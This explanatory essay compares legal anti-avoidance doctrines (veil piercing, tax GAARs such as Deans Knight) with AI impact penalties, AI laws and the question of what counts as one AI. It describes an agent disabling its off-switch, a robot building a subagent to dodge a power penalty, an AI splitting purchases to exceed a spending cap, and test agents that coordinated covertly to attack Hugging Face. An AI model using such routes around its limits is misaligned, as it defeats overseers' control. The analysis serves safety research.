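Both studies suggest that judges explain their veil-piercing decisions in consistent ways, which somewhat weakens the claim that piercing is random. Neither study shows that lawyers can predict a judgment, because the programs analyzed opinions that judges wrote after making their decisions, so the text already reflected the result.

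### Are the results right?

Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims. He concluded that in about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the shareholders had deceived creditors or improperly taken the company's assets. Most commentators accept either as a good reason to make shareholders pay.

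That is a respectable result for such a vague doctrine, but the standard is lenient because it depends on what a court could have found, not on what happened. In about 75 decisions, shareholders lost their limited liability without either of these reasons, though some of those decisions may have had another good reason, such as the purpose of a statute. Gevurtz looked only at decisions that upheld piercing, so his study measures over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. To find out how many dishonest shareholders escaped liability, someone would have to apply the same test to cases in which courts refused to pierce.

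Macey and Mitts also think that judges generally reach the correct result but explain it badly. This is weaker evidence, because Macey and Mitts judge correctness by their own three reasons for piercing the veil. One of those, achieving a statute's purpose, is broad enough to justify many different outcomes.

### Should courts abandon piercing?

In *Abolishing Veil Piercing* (2001), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge called for courts to abandon the doctrine. He argued that opinions begin with vague generalities and end with bare conclusions, so business owners cannot tell what they must do to keep their limited liability. He wanted courts to ask instead whether the shareholder had done anything that made them directly liable, such as committing fraud. According to Hodge and Sachs, he proposed a separate rule for corporate groups, under which creditors could collect from a parent company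 that had set up a subsidiary solely to shift risks onto others.

Direct liability also has the advantage of matching the remedy to the wrong. If Rosa took $60,000 that belonged to her creditors, a court can make her return it under fraudulent transfer law. If the court pierces the veil instead, she must pay the whole $80,000, although she may have had nothing to do with the other $20,000 of the loss.

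In reply, Gevurtz uses his study to argue that if courts usually have a rational ground for piercing, they could keep the doctrine and state it more simply, in terms of deception and taking assets. Thompson adds that a fixed rule would be easy to avoid. States already limit dividends by formula, but some shareholders still find ways to leave their companies with few assets.

Texas chose a middle course in 1989, after its courts had pierced the veil on very broad grounds. Under the new statute, someone suing over a company's contract could no longer rely on the company's failure to follow corporate formalities. To hold a shareholder liable for fraud, they had to show that the shareholder had used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for the shareholder's own direct benefit. Thompson points out that the statute did not cover torts or other grounds for piercing, such as too little capital.

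This approach suits contracts, because a supplier who wants more protection can ask for a guarantee. Applied to torts, it would do little for the pedestrian, because a company can put a badly insured van on the road without deceiving anyone. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay for torts in proportion to their holdings once the company's assets run out. A shareholder with 1 percent would owe 1 percent of the unpaid damages, and the victim would not have to prove domination or fraud. Few commentators have adopted the idea. Collecting small sums from thousands of shareholders would be expensive, but that objection is weak for companies with one owner, whose veils courts already pierce most often.

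## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Thompson defended veil piercing partly because shareholders would find ways around a fixed rule. Tax law has the same problem because professional advisers search each new provision for gaps. Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) to their specific ones. A GAAR lets the tax authority cancel a tax benefit when a transaction obeys the words of the law but defeats its purpose. If the transaction breaks a specific rule, the authority does not need the GAAR.

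The US Supreme Court applied an early version of the idea in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another business. If the company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she formed a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, dissolved the new company within days and sold the shares herself. On paper this was a tax-free reorganisation followed by a lightly taxed sale. The Court agreed that people may lawfully reduce their taxes, but held that Congress had intended the tax-free treatment for reorganisations of a business, and this one had no business purpose.

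### The Canadian test

Canada enacted its GAAR in 1988. In 1985–86 its corporate tax revenue had fallen $1.2 billion short of the first forecast, and officials mostly blamed companies' unexpected use of old losses. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) sets out three questions that a judge must answer in order:

1. **Was there a tax benefit?** Reducing, avoiding or deferring tax all count. The judge may compare what the taxpayer did with what they would reasonably have done otherwise.
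2. **Was there an avoidance transaction?** Until 2024 this meant a transaction whose primary purpose was the tax benefit. One such transaction in a series is enough.
3. **Was it abusive?** The judge works out why Parliament enacted the provision, using its text, context and history, and then decides whether the result of the transaction frustrates that reason.

The taxpayer has to show that there was no tax benefit or that the transaction had a genuine non-tax purpose. The government has to prove clear abuse. Judges may not rely on their own moral views or on a general tax policy that they cannot trace to the provisions in question.

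### Deans Knight

Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research and food additive company in British Columbia, had nearly $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits by the end of 2007. It had no profits to set them against, and by November it had only six months of cash left. A profitable business would have paid for those losses, but under section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act, once someone acquires control of a company, the company can deduct its earlier business losses only if it carries on the same or a similar business. Canadian courts read "control" here as de jure control, which generally means holding enough shares to elect most of the board.

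The company found a buyer in Matco, a venture capital firm. They proceeded as follows:

1. In early 2008 a new parent company, Newco, took over all the company's shares.
2. Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through his own holding company, which did not sign the investment agreement. An agreement among all the shareholders could have given Matco de jure control, and this purchase prevented that.
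3. In May 2008 the company moved its assets and debts to Newco, leaving little except the tax losses.
4. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture that it could convert into 35 percent of the votes and 79 percent of the equity. It also guaranteed Newco at least $800,000 for the remaining shares, which carried 65 percent of the votes, but Newco did not have to sell them.
5. Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to buy high-yield debt. In March 2009 the company, now renamed Deans Knight Income Corporation, raised just over $100 million from the public for this purpose.
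6. In April a Matco affiliate bought Newco's remaining shares. After the public offering, they were no longer a majority.

From 2009 to 2012, the company used nearly $65 million of the old deductions and credits. Both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control under section 111(5). But from May 2008 until the new business arrived, the agreement gave Matco most of what a majority shareholder would have had.

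| Usual power of a majority shareholder | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Choose the directors | Newco had to use its best efforts to install two named executives and a Matco nominee |
| Issue shares, change the by-laws or wind up the company | Only with Matco's consent |
| Receive dividends | The board could declare none without Matco's consent |
| Choose the company's business, through the board | The company could only examine and pursue the opportunity that Matco presented |

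The Tax Court found that the company had taken part freely and that there was no abuse. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision, reasoning that Matco had "actual control". In May 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to one but objected to both lower courts' method. Justice Rowe thought they had replaced one test of control with another when they should have asked why Parliament cared about control. He distinguished the means Parliament had chosen ("the how") from its reason ("the why"), which was to stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company so that it could use its losses against a different business's income, for the benefit of new shareholders.

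In his view, the transactions had produced this result. The company had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only its tax losses connected it to its past. Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control by contract. The company could in theory refuse Matco's proposal, but then Newco would lose the $800,000 guarantee when it badly needed money. Newco could also look for another buyer for its shares, but nobody was likely to pay more for a company that could do nothing without Matco's consent.

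The Court denied the tax benefit without attributing Newco's shares to Matco or changing the meaning of control in section 111(5). Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) said it would forfeit about $21.6 million that it had prepaid in 2014 to limit interest and penalties.

### The dissent

Justice Côté argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen de jure control. Since 1988 the Act had also contained a test of de facto control, which Parliament had used in other provisions but not in this one. She reasoned that if legislators leave a highly foreseeable gap, they probably meant to leave it. She also thought that "functional equivalence" had no known boundaries. An outside contract does not bind a company in the way its own constitution does, so she would not treat the two as equivalent. Investors might now avoid struggling companies because they could not tell which terms were safe.

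Rowe explained why Parliament chose a test of de jure rather than de facto control. De facto control can exist through mere influence, so a de facto test would have caught a lender whose strict terms made a struggling company dependent on it, even if the lender never interfered. De jure control was a rough but clear proxy, and Parliament could use it because the GAAR existed as a last resort. Someone might therefore choose the narrower test without approving of everything that falls outside it.

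Côté's argument about unclear boundaries is stronger. Rowe said that some transactions short of de jure control would not abuse the provision, but he did not say how many of Matco's rights an investor could have without abusing it. In *Blurred Lines*, Ding (2023) describes the decision as leading to a "results-driven" regime. Two years before the decision, in *Alta Energy*, the same court refused to apply the GAAR to a company that used Luxembourg to avoid Canadian tax, because it found that Canada had knowingly accepted this in a treaty. Advisers therefore have to predict whether a court will find that a gap in the law was intended.

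Uncertainty was still less of a hardship for this company than for most taxpayers, because it had expert advice and its prospectus warned investors that the tax agency might successfully challenge the losses.

### Canada's 2024 amendments

Canada's Parliament strengthened the GAAR in 2024 through Bill C-59. According to Investment Executive's *New penalty remains as GAAR legislation tabled*, a transaction now counts as avoidance if the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes", and the tax authority generally has three more years to reassess. An earlier draft would have presumed abuse when a transaction significantly lacked economic substance. The final version treats this as an important consideration that "tends to indicate" abuse, so the taxpayer does not start with the burden of disproving abuse.

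The government had also planned to state that the GAAR applies whether or not Parliament foresaw the strategy. Blakes' *Select Tax Measures in Canada's Bill C-59* explains that the government dropped this statement because *Deans Knight* had settled the point.

The amendments added a penalty of 25 percent of the tax benefit. Doane Grant Thornton's *Significant changes to GAAR* lists the exceptions, which include transactions that the taxpayer disclosed to the tax agency and those "identical or almost identical" to ones that case law or official guidance had cleared. The first exception is a sensible response to Côté's concern, because a taxpayer who is unsure about a plan can report it and risk losing only the tax benefit.

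### Double reasonableness in Britain

Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. According to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, arrangements are abusive if, given the relevant tax provisions, nobody could reasonably think it reasonable to enter into them or carry them out. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still rule for the taxpayer if someone else could reasonably take the opposite view. Under this test, Deans Knight could have pointed out that a trial judge and a Supreme Court justice had found no abuse, although they were applying a different test.

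The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must obtain an opinion from an advisory panel before it finally cancels a tax advantage under the rule. The panel decides only whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. Courts must take its opinion into account but do not have to follow it. A favourable opinion should be very helpful to the taxpayer, since it is hard to argue that no reasonable person could hold the panel's view. If the opinion is unfavourable, the court must still decide whether a reasonable person could consider the arrangement reasonable.

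Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) counts only four opinions in the panel's first four years, the first published in August 2017. Two concerned similar schemes that rewarded employees through the purchase and sale of gold. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counts 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80 percent of them about contrived employment schemes. The newest opinion, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026), concerns people who gave company shares to an employee trust to reduce inheritance tax.

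Two opinions on loans show that the panel distinguishes between avoidance arrangements. A small company owes tax when it lends money to a shareholder and the loan goes unpaid for too long. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 16 December 2020* (2021), the panel found an artificial repayment of such a loan unreasonable. But Taxation's *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers* describes another arrangement to avoid this tax that the panel considered reasonable, even though it exploited a shortcoming in the law and went against the law's policy. A Canadian court that found the same conflict with policy might well have called the arrangement abuse.

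HMRC chooses which cases to refer, and its commissioners appoint the panel's members. The opinions are therefore a poor sample of British tax planning and a weak guide to how the panel would treat a typical borderline case. Tax Adviser suggests that a broader range of opinions would help taxpayers understand the rule.

### Economic substance in the United States

American judges developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it other than those effects.

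This differs from the Canadian test, in which the judge looks mainly at the purpose of the provision. The difference could matter in a case like *Deans Knight*. The public investors bought real debt and took real risks, so that part of the plan had plenty of substance. But using this company instead of a new one had no obvious purpose except to use its tax losses. The result of an American-style test might depend on whether the court treated the investment or the choice of company as the transaction.

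If a transaction lacks economic substance, the penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Having acted in good faith on professional advice is not a defense.

In the U.S. Tax Court case *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), a doctor set up two companies that supposedly insured his own businesses. RSM explains that the businesses were meant to deduct the premiums, while the insurers would owe no tax on them. The court found that the arrangement had no economic substance. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Upholds IRS Penalties on Microcaptive Insurance Scheme* (2025) reports that the court upheld the increased penalty for 2014 and 2015. Disclosure after filing the return was too late to avoid that penalty.

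In *Patel*, the Tax Court also held unanimously that a court must find the doctrine relevant before applying the two conditions. In *Liberty Global* (2023), a federal court in Colorado had held that this first step was unnecessary. Liberty Global had used a mismatch in the starting dates of the 2017 tax reform to shelter a large gain. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that the Colorado decision had been appealed by the time of *Patel*.

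The Tax Court's reading is better for ordinary taxpayers. Without a relevance test, the doctrine could threaten routine choices, such as an owner lending money to her company instead of buying more shares purely because the company can deduct the interest. But Baker McKenzie's *Tax Court holds that relevancy determination is required to apply Section 7701(o)* points out that *Patel* gave no comprehensive standard for relevance. The court looked to earlier insurance cases, which offer little help with a new kind of transaction. A penalty without a good-faith defence is hard to justify when taxpayers cannot tell whether the test applies to them.

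### PepsiCo and the missing alternative

Most disputes in Canada concern abuse, but the tax benefit can be just as hard to establish. In August 2025 Australia's High Court ruled for PepsiCo by four to three. An Australian bottler, Schweppes, bought drink concentrate from a company in the PepsiCo group and used the Pepsi and Gatorade brands without paying a separate royalty. The tax office argued that part of the price was really a royalty, on which PepsiCo owed tax. It argued in the alternative that PepsiCo owed diverted profits tax, an anti-avoidance measure in the same part of the law as Australia's general anti-avoidance rule.

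To find a tax benefit under this measure, the court had to compare the actual deal with a reasonable alternative. The majority saw no reasonable alternative in which Schweppes would have paid a royalty, so there was no benefit to cancel. The close vote shows how much can depend on a hypothetical contract. The comparison was easier in *Deans Knight*, since the company would have paid more tax without the old losses.

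### Do these rules deter avoidance?

If a GAAR only takes back the tax benefit, a taxpayer who loses is not much worse off than if they had never tried. Let q be the chance that the authority discovers a scheme and defeats it, k the penalty as a fraction of the tax at stake, and c the scheme's cost as a fraction of that tax. Ignoring interest, the scheme is profitable on average if

q < (1 − c) / (1 + k).

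The table assumes that the scheme costs 10 percent of the tax at stake.

| Rule | Penalty | Scheme pays if the chance of defeat is below |
|---|---|---|
| Canada before the 2024 penalty | None | 90% |
| United States, with disclosure | 20% | 75% |
| Canada now, without disclosure | 25% | 72% |
| United States, without disclosure | 40% | 64% |
| Britain | 60% | 56% |

Even the British penalty would not deter someone who thinks the authority is unlikely to notice. The extra three years Canada allows for reassessment may therefore matter as much as the penalty, because they raise q by giving the authority more time to notice.

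Good evidence that these rules deter avoidance is scarce. Schemes that people abandon never reach a court or panel, so a small number of cases could mean that a rule works well or that the authority seldom uses it. The price of the losses in *Deans Knight* is weak evidence of deterrence. Newco received about $3.8 million for nearly $90 million of deductions and credits, roughly 4 cents on the dollar. The risk of a challenge may have lowered the price, but Newco's shortage of cash and the work of finding a profitable business would have lowered it too. Comparing the prices of similar loss companies before and after the 2024 penalty would give better evidence.

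### Certainty and designing around the rules

The strongest argument against a GAAR is that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act. When a judge decides afterwards that a transaction defeated the purpose of a provision, the taxpayer is held liable under a rule that Parliament never wrote down. Officials also gain bargaining power, because a cautious taxpayer may settle rather than test an uncertain claim in court.

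The history of section 111(5) shows the weakness of specific anti-avoidance rules. The first version, in 1958, applied if people who had owned no shares at the end of the previous year acquired more than half of the company. By 1960 a tax adviser had pointed out that a buyer could avoid it by purchasing a single share before the year ended. Parliament switched to a test of control in 1963, and later had to deal with buyers who acquired an option on a majority of the shares rather than the shares. From each change, planners could see exactly what to avoid next, and honest companies had to learn a longer set of rules.

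A GAAR does not end the cycle of legislators writing specific rules and planners working around them. EY's *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight* (2023) notes that Parliament later added section 256.1 to stop this kind of planning. It can treat someone as having acquired control if their shares are worth more than 75 percent of the company and one of their main reasons for staying below de jure control was to avoid limits like section 111(5). Matco's debenture was convertible into 79 percent of the equity. A planner who reads the new section will stop at 74 percent, and the tax authority will have to rely on the GAAR again.

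## How an AI system's influence can sit outside the system

An AI system trained to get the highest possible score can learn to exploit gaps in a numerical limit, as a tax planner exploits gaps in tax law, even if nobody taught it to look for them. In 2019 three researchers proposed a penalty on actions that give such a system more power. A year later Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argued that a system could avoid the penalty by building a second system and letting that one hold the power.

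### A penalty for gaining power

Designers often train an AI agent with a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and they can easily leave something out. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function omits it. Correcting the function afterwards does not repair the equipment. The paper therefore proposes subtracting points whenever an action changes how well the agent could do at other goals.

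The designer first chooses a set of these auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at that goal, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summing over the auxiliary goals.

The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

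where R is the reward for its actual task and λ sets how cautious it should be.

Suppose a delivery robot can pick up a master key. It could earn 10 points on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another without the key, or 14 and 7 with it. The penalty is 4 + 1 = 5, or 31 percent of the original total of 16. If λ is 0.67, the standard setting in the 2019 experiments, picking up the key reduces the robot's reward by 0.21 points. The robot should pick it up only if the key adds more than that to its delivery reward.

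The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could hide from its operators without penalty, since hiding preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose.

Turner and colleagues chose to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also considered comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. Under that comparison, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would be gone if the robot had never acted.

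They tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where an agent could damage things on its way to a goal. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent an irreversible side effect, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to reach different goals tend to rise and fall together. The simplest version still disabled its own off-switch, because the benefit of doing so came one step after the period the penalty covered. A version that predicts several steps ahead can detect that benefit.

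Turner included this work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The experiments are limited evidence about power because the agents could only move in four directions or stand still, so they could not build anything.

### The second robot

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, posted in February 2020, describes a robot beside three parts that it can assemble into a second robot. Its task is to get any robot onto a blue button, and the one auxiliary goal is to get any robot onto a red button. The red button represents a dangerous power, so the penalty should keep the first robot from getting into a better position to press it.

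The first robot can proceed as follows:

1. It assembles the second robot without legs and programs it to stand still for two turns, then do whatever the first robot wants done.
2. It attaches the legs. The first robot could still reach the red button exactly as fast as before, so neither step has cost it anything.
3. It does nothing from then on. The penalty now compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is zero whatever the second robot does.

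The second robot can go anywhere, including onto the red button.

This thought experiment, backed by mathematics, shows that a plan for avoiding the penalty exists, but not that a trained system would find it. The agent would have to be able to program another agent. The gridworld agents of 2019 were far from being able to do this, but today's language models do it routinely.

### Repairs to the penalty

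One obvious fix is to go back to comparing against a world in which the first robot never acted, which Turner and colleagues rejected. The robot could then be penalised even for standing still. In Armstrong's example, the first robot starts 8 moves from the red button, and he initially penalises it only for getting closer to that button. It can reach the blue button in 9 moves through a short corridor past the red one, or in 28 moves by a detour.

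The table assumes that each turn of delay reduces a reward by 5 percent and that building the second robot takes five turns.

| Plan | Turns to reach the blue button | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot takes the detour | 28 | 0.24 | None |
| First robot takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.63 | Yes, because the red button comes within its reach |
| First robot builds a second, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.49 | None |

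When the second robot is next to the red button, it could press the button in one move. The penalty formula depends only on what the first robot could achieve, and the first robot is still eight moves away. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could get the button pressed by shouting, and the penalty would reflect this. The first robot therefore avoids the penalty by giving up some of its control.

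The repair still triggers the penalty if the second robot heads for the red button, because the first robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, which raises its measured ability. But the second robot can have the power to press the button without triggering the penalty, as long as it doesn't use it. This restriction is much weaker than the original one, and the problem with the vase also returns.

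Penalising losses of ability as well makes the plan harder but does not rule it out. Suppose the first robot has to give its legs to the second. Without legs, it cannot reach the red button, which counts as a loss unless the second robot will go there on its orders. Armstrong's solution is a second robot that obeys but always takes eight turns to arrive, so the first robot's measured ability does not change.

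Another repair is to look further ahead, as Turner and colleagues did for the off-switch. The calculation then requires an assumption about how the first robot will behave over the next few turns. If the assumption is anything other than doing nothing, the second robot can behave well whenever the first follows the assumed course, and do as it likes once the first departs from it. If the assumption is that the first robot does nothing, the second cannot tell the calculation from reality. Armstrong regards that version as effectively equivalent to the previous repair, with the same gap.

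A more direct approach would be to count the second robot's abilities as well, but the formula would first have to identify that robot as an agent. Armstrong asks what distinguishes a robot programmed to roll past the red button from a boulder rolling past it, since neither can turn aside. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a causal definition, in which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. If someone moved the blue button, a robot that plans its route would turn, but the boulder would keep rolling. The test would not count a robot with a fixed route as an agent unless it also covered the process that chose the route.

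A commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with doing nothing. The agent would then be penalized for any high level of ability, whatever the cause, and could reduce the penalty by stopping people nearby from becoming good at an auxiliary goal. The commenter concluded that the penalty cannot distinguish humans from subagents, and that people use complex rules to decide such questions. For example, if a couple's son breaks a vase, who is responsible depends partly on his age.

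Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. His argument is good when the aim is to keep an agent from breaking vases, because that doesn't require assigning blame. It is less convincing when a second agent holds the power, because someone then has to decide whose abilities to count, which is a question of attribution.

Armstrong thinks the problem extends beyond subagents. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can reduce it by restricting itself. A robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without incurring a penalty. In his extreme case, a robot sits inside a far more powerful one that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. An *Appendix* to his posts adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to keep the first agent's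 prospects at a level where the penalty is low.

### Other measures

Before 2019, researchers had considered limiting an agent's empowerment, which measures how much its actions can affect what it later observes. In a world without chance, an agent that can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Turner and colleagues object that this measure depends too much on how a programmer encodes the actions. If one command replaces a series of five, the agent can reach more outcomes with the same number of commands, although it can do nothing new. Empowerment would probably not account for the second robot either, because a robot that ignores the first one's orders gives the first one no more choices.

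*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three other problems with the 2019 penalty. The penalty requires someone to calculate the best possible performance on every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. The 2026 method accepts other kinds of score in place of the Q values and adjusts λ while the agent works. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen level, so it can guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

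This makes the approach more practical for systems too complex for the original calculation. It does not by itself solve Armstrong's problem, because someone still has to choose what to score. If the score covers only the first robot's actions, the guarantee does not extend to the second robot.

### Four places for influence

Armstrong's second robot is one of several places where an AI system's influence can sit. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order up to $10,000 of supplies a day without approval. The system is trying to order $30,000 worth and has several ways to do it.

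| Where the influence sits | What the system could do | Evidence of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same weights | Start two more copies, each with its own $10,000 limit | Records of who started each copy, and messages between them |
| Subagents with other weights | Give the extra orders to a cheaper model from another developer | Instructions, a shared budget, or the power to stop the subagent |
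| Outside AI services | Ask another company's purchasing service to place the orders | The request, and the other company's own records |
| People or companies | Pay a supplier to deliver early, or persuade a pharmacist to place the order | Payments, conversations, and what the person would otherwise have done |

Copies of a model are the easiest to recognise because they share weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whether they are one agent or several depends on one's theory of AI identity. Copies are likely to react similarly to the same situation, which can make it easier for them to cooperate. But identical weights are weak evidence that two copies work together. For example, two unconnected hospitals may use the same model with different instructions.

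In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. About 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal model and 5 percent on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators could tell the agents apart because OpenAI had a separate transcript for each run, and they traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote them.

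An investigator trying to connect the hospital's system to a cheaper model from another developer would have to look at who gave the instructions and who could change them, because comparing the models' weights will not show the link. This is straightforward if the subagent asks for approval before each order, but much harder if it received one instruction a month ago and has worked alone since, like Armstrong's second robot.

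The purchasing service is different because the hospital's system neither created it nor runs it. The service has many other customers and can refuse a request. The hospital can see what its system asked for, but it needs the other company's cooperation to find out what happened next. The 2019 penalty would also tend to overlook the system's use of the service, because the system could have used it all along and its abilities hardly change when it does.

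Persuasion is the hardest to establish because the pharmacist has the authority to place the order and may have planned to do so anyway. One conversation will rarely show whether the system changed the pharmacist's decision. If the system advises hundreds of pharmacists, the hospital could withhold the system's advice from some of them at random and compare the two groups' orders. The difference would measure the system's influence on the group, but it would not identify which orders the system had caused.

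### AI laws that add up companies

Current American state laws on advanced AI also aggregate, but they add up the revenue of companies and the computing power used to train a model. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, set two thresholds:

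- A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The definitions leave "control" undefined, so the test combines an open standard with a fixed sum.

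Suppose an AI laboratory earns $200 million a year, and a sister company under the same parent earns $350 million from advertising. Their combined revenue is $550 million, so the laboratory counts as large. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models. Moving the advertising business into another company that the parent controls would not remove these duties.

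The computing threshold prevents a similar manoeuvre because the law adds up the stages of a model's training. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for later fine-tuning has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, so the model is covered. But the law does not add up the training of several models. Two separately trained models that each used 6 × 10²⁵ operations both stay below the threshold, even if the developer designed them to work together.

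Neither threshold depends on how many copies of a model are running or whether they act together. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million and no affiliates is not "large", however many copies it runs.

SB 53 applies a causation test to harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes such harm if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This test works reasonably well when a frontier model gives a smaller one detailed instructions, but it is harder to apply when the smaller model has made most of the decisions itself.

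Illinois has adopted a similar law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, effective January 1, 2027. Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text, *Public Act 104-0538*, uses a $500 million test and counts affiliates' revenue, like California's law. An earlier version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines an affiliate in the same words as California.

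The Illinois law adds a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase familiar from takeover law, to its definition of "person". Three independent companies that train a frontier model together might therefore count as one developer, even if none of them controls the others. The phrase probably does not cover three AI agents, because the definition lists individuals, businesses and other organisations, and an AI agent is none of these.

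Focusing on companies makes sense when one developer runs a thousand copies of its own model, because the same company is responsible for all of them and adding up the copies would not change who has to comply. The approach is limited when influence crosses from one company to another. An AI system may work through a customer that runs its own copy, another developer whose model acts as a subagent, or a purchasing service, but that alone does not make these companies affiliates.

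California could revise its thresholds. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on agents acting together would make both difficult. Developers cannot know beforehand which agents will cooperate, and outsiders could check only if developers recorded each agent's run and shared the records with them.

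## Applying legal control tests to AI copies, subagents and intermediaries

Before officials can add up what several AI agents hold, they have to decide which agents count as one actor. AI agents have no equivalent of the company register, which lists each company once. A user can also start and delete hundreds of agents in an afternoon.

### What counts as one AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the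 agent that approved the connection.

How many AIs took part depends on what "the same AI" means. AI safety researchers use the phrase in several senses:

- Two agents may run on identical weights, or on versions that developers adapted from one original model.
- They may work from the same conversation, so that each has read what the other has read.
- They may keep separate conversations but read and write the same notes, which lets them follow a common plan.
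- They may have earned the same reward in training, even if they run on different models.

Shared weights and a shared incentive do not always occur together. If one copy of a model writes a program and another checks it for faults, the two have the same weights but may share nothing else. Two models with different weights have a reason to help each other if trainers reward them for a joint result.

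Philosophers have not settled the question either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites six ways to define an AI self: as its weights, a single running instance, the collective of instances, its lineage, its character, or the model together with its tools and surroundings. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers grouping a model's instances by persona, meaning a stable set of character traits. The main objection is that instances with the same persona share no memories or intentions and can hold contradictory beliefs. That is a good reason not to add up their holdings on the basis of persona, since two such instances may work for rival companies.

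An AI system can also change over time. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines the resulting question of when an altered system is still the one that passed the first assessment.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib avoid much of the philosophy by asking why the law needs to identify AIs. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, the person or company the AI acts for, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because the principal may be abroad or unable to pay, or may have taken every reasonable precaution and still been unable to foresee what the AI would do.

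They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, so courts need to tell the twins apart. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences and transfer her money to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter them, courts have to punish both, as if they were one agent. Whether the law should treat the twins as one agent or two therefore depends on their goals.

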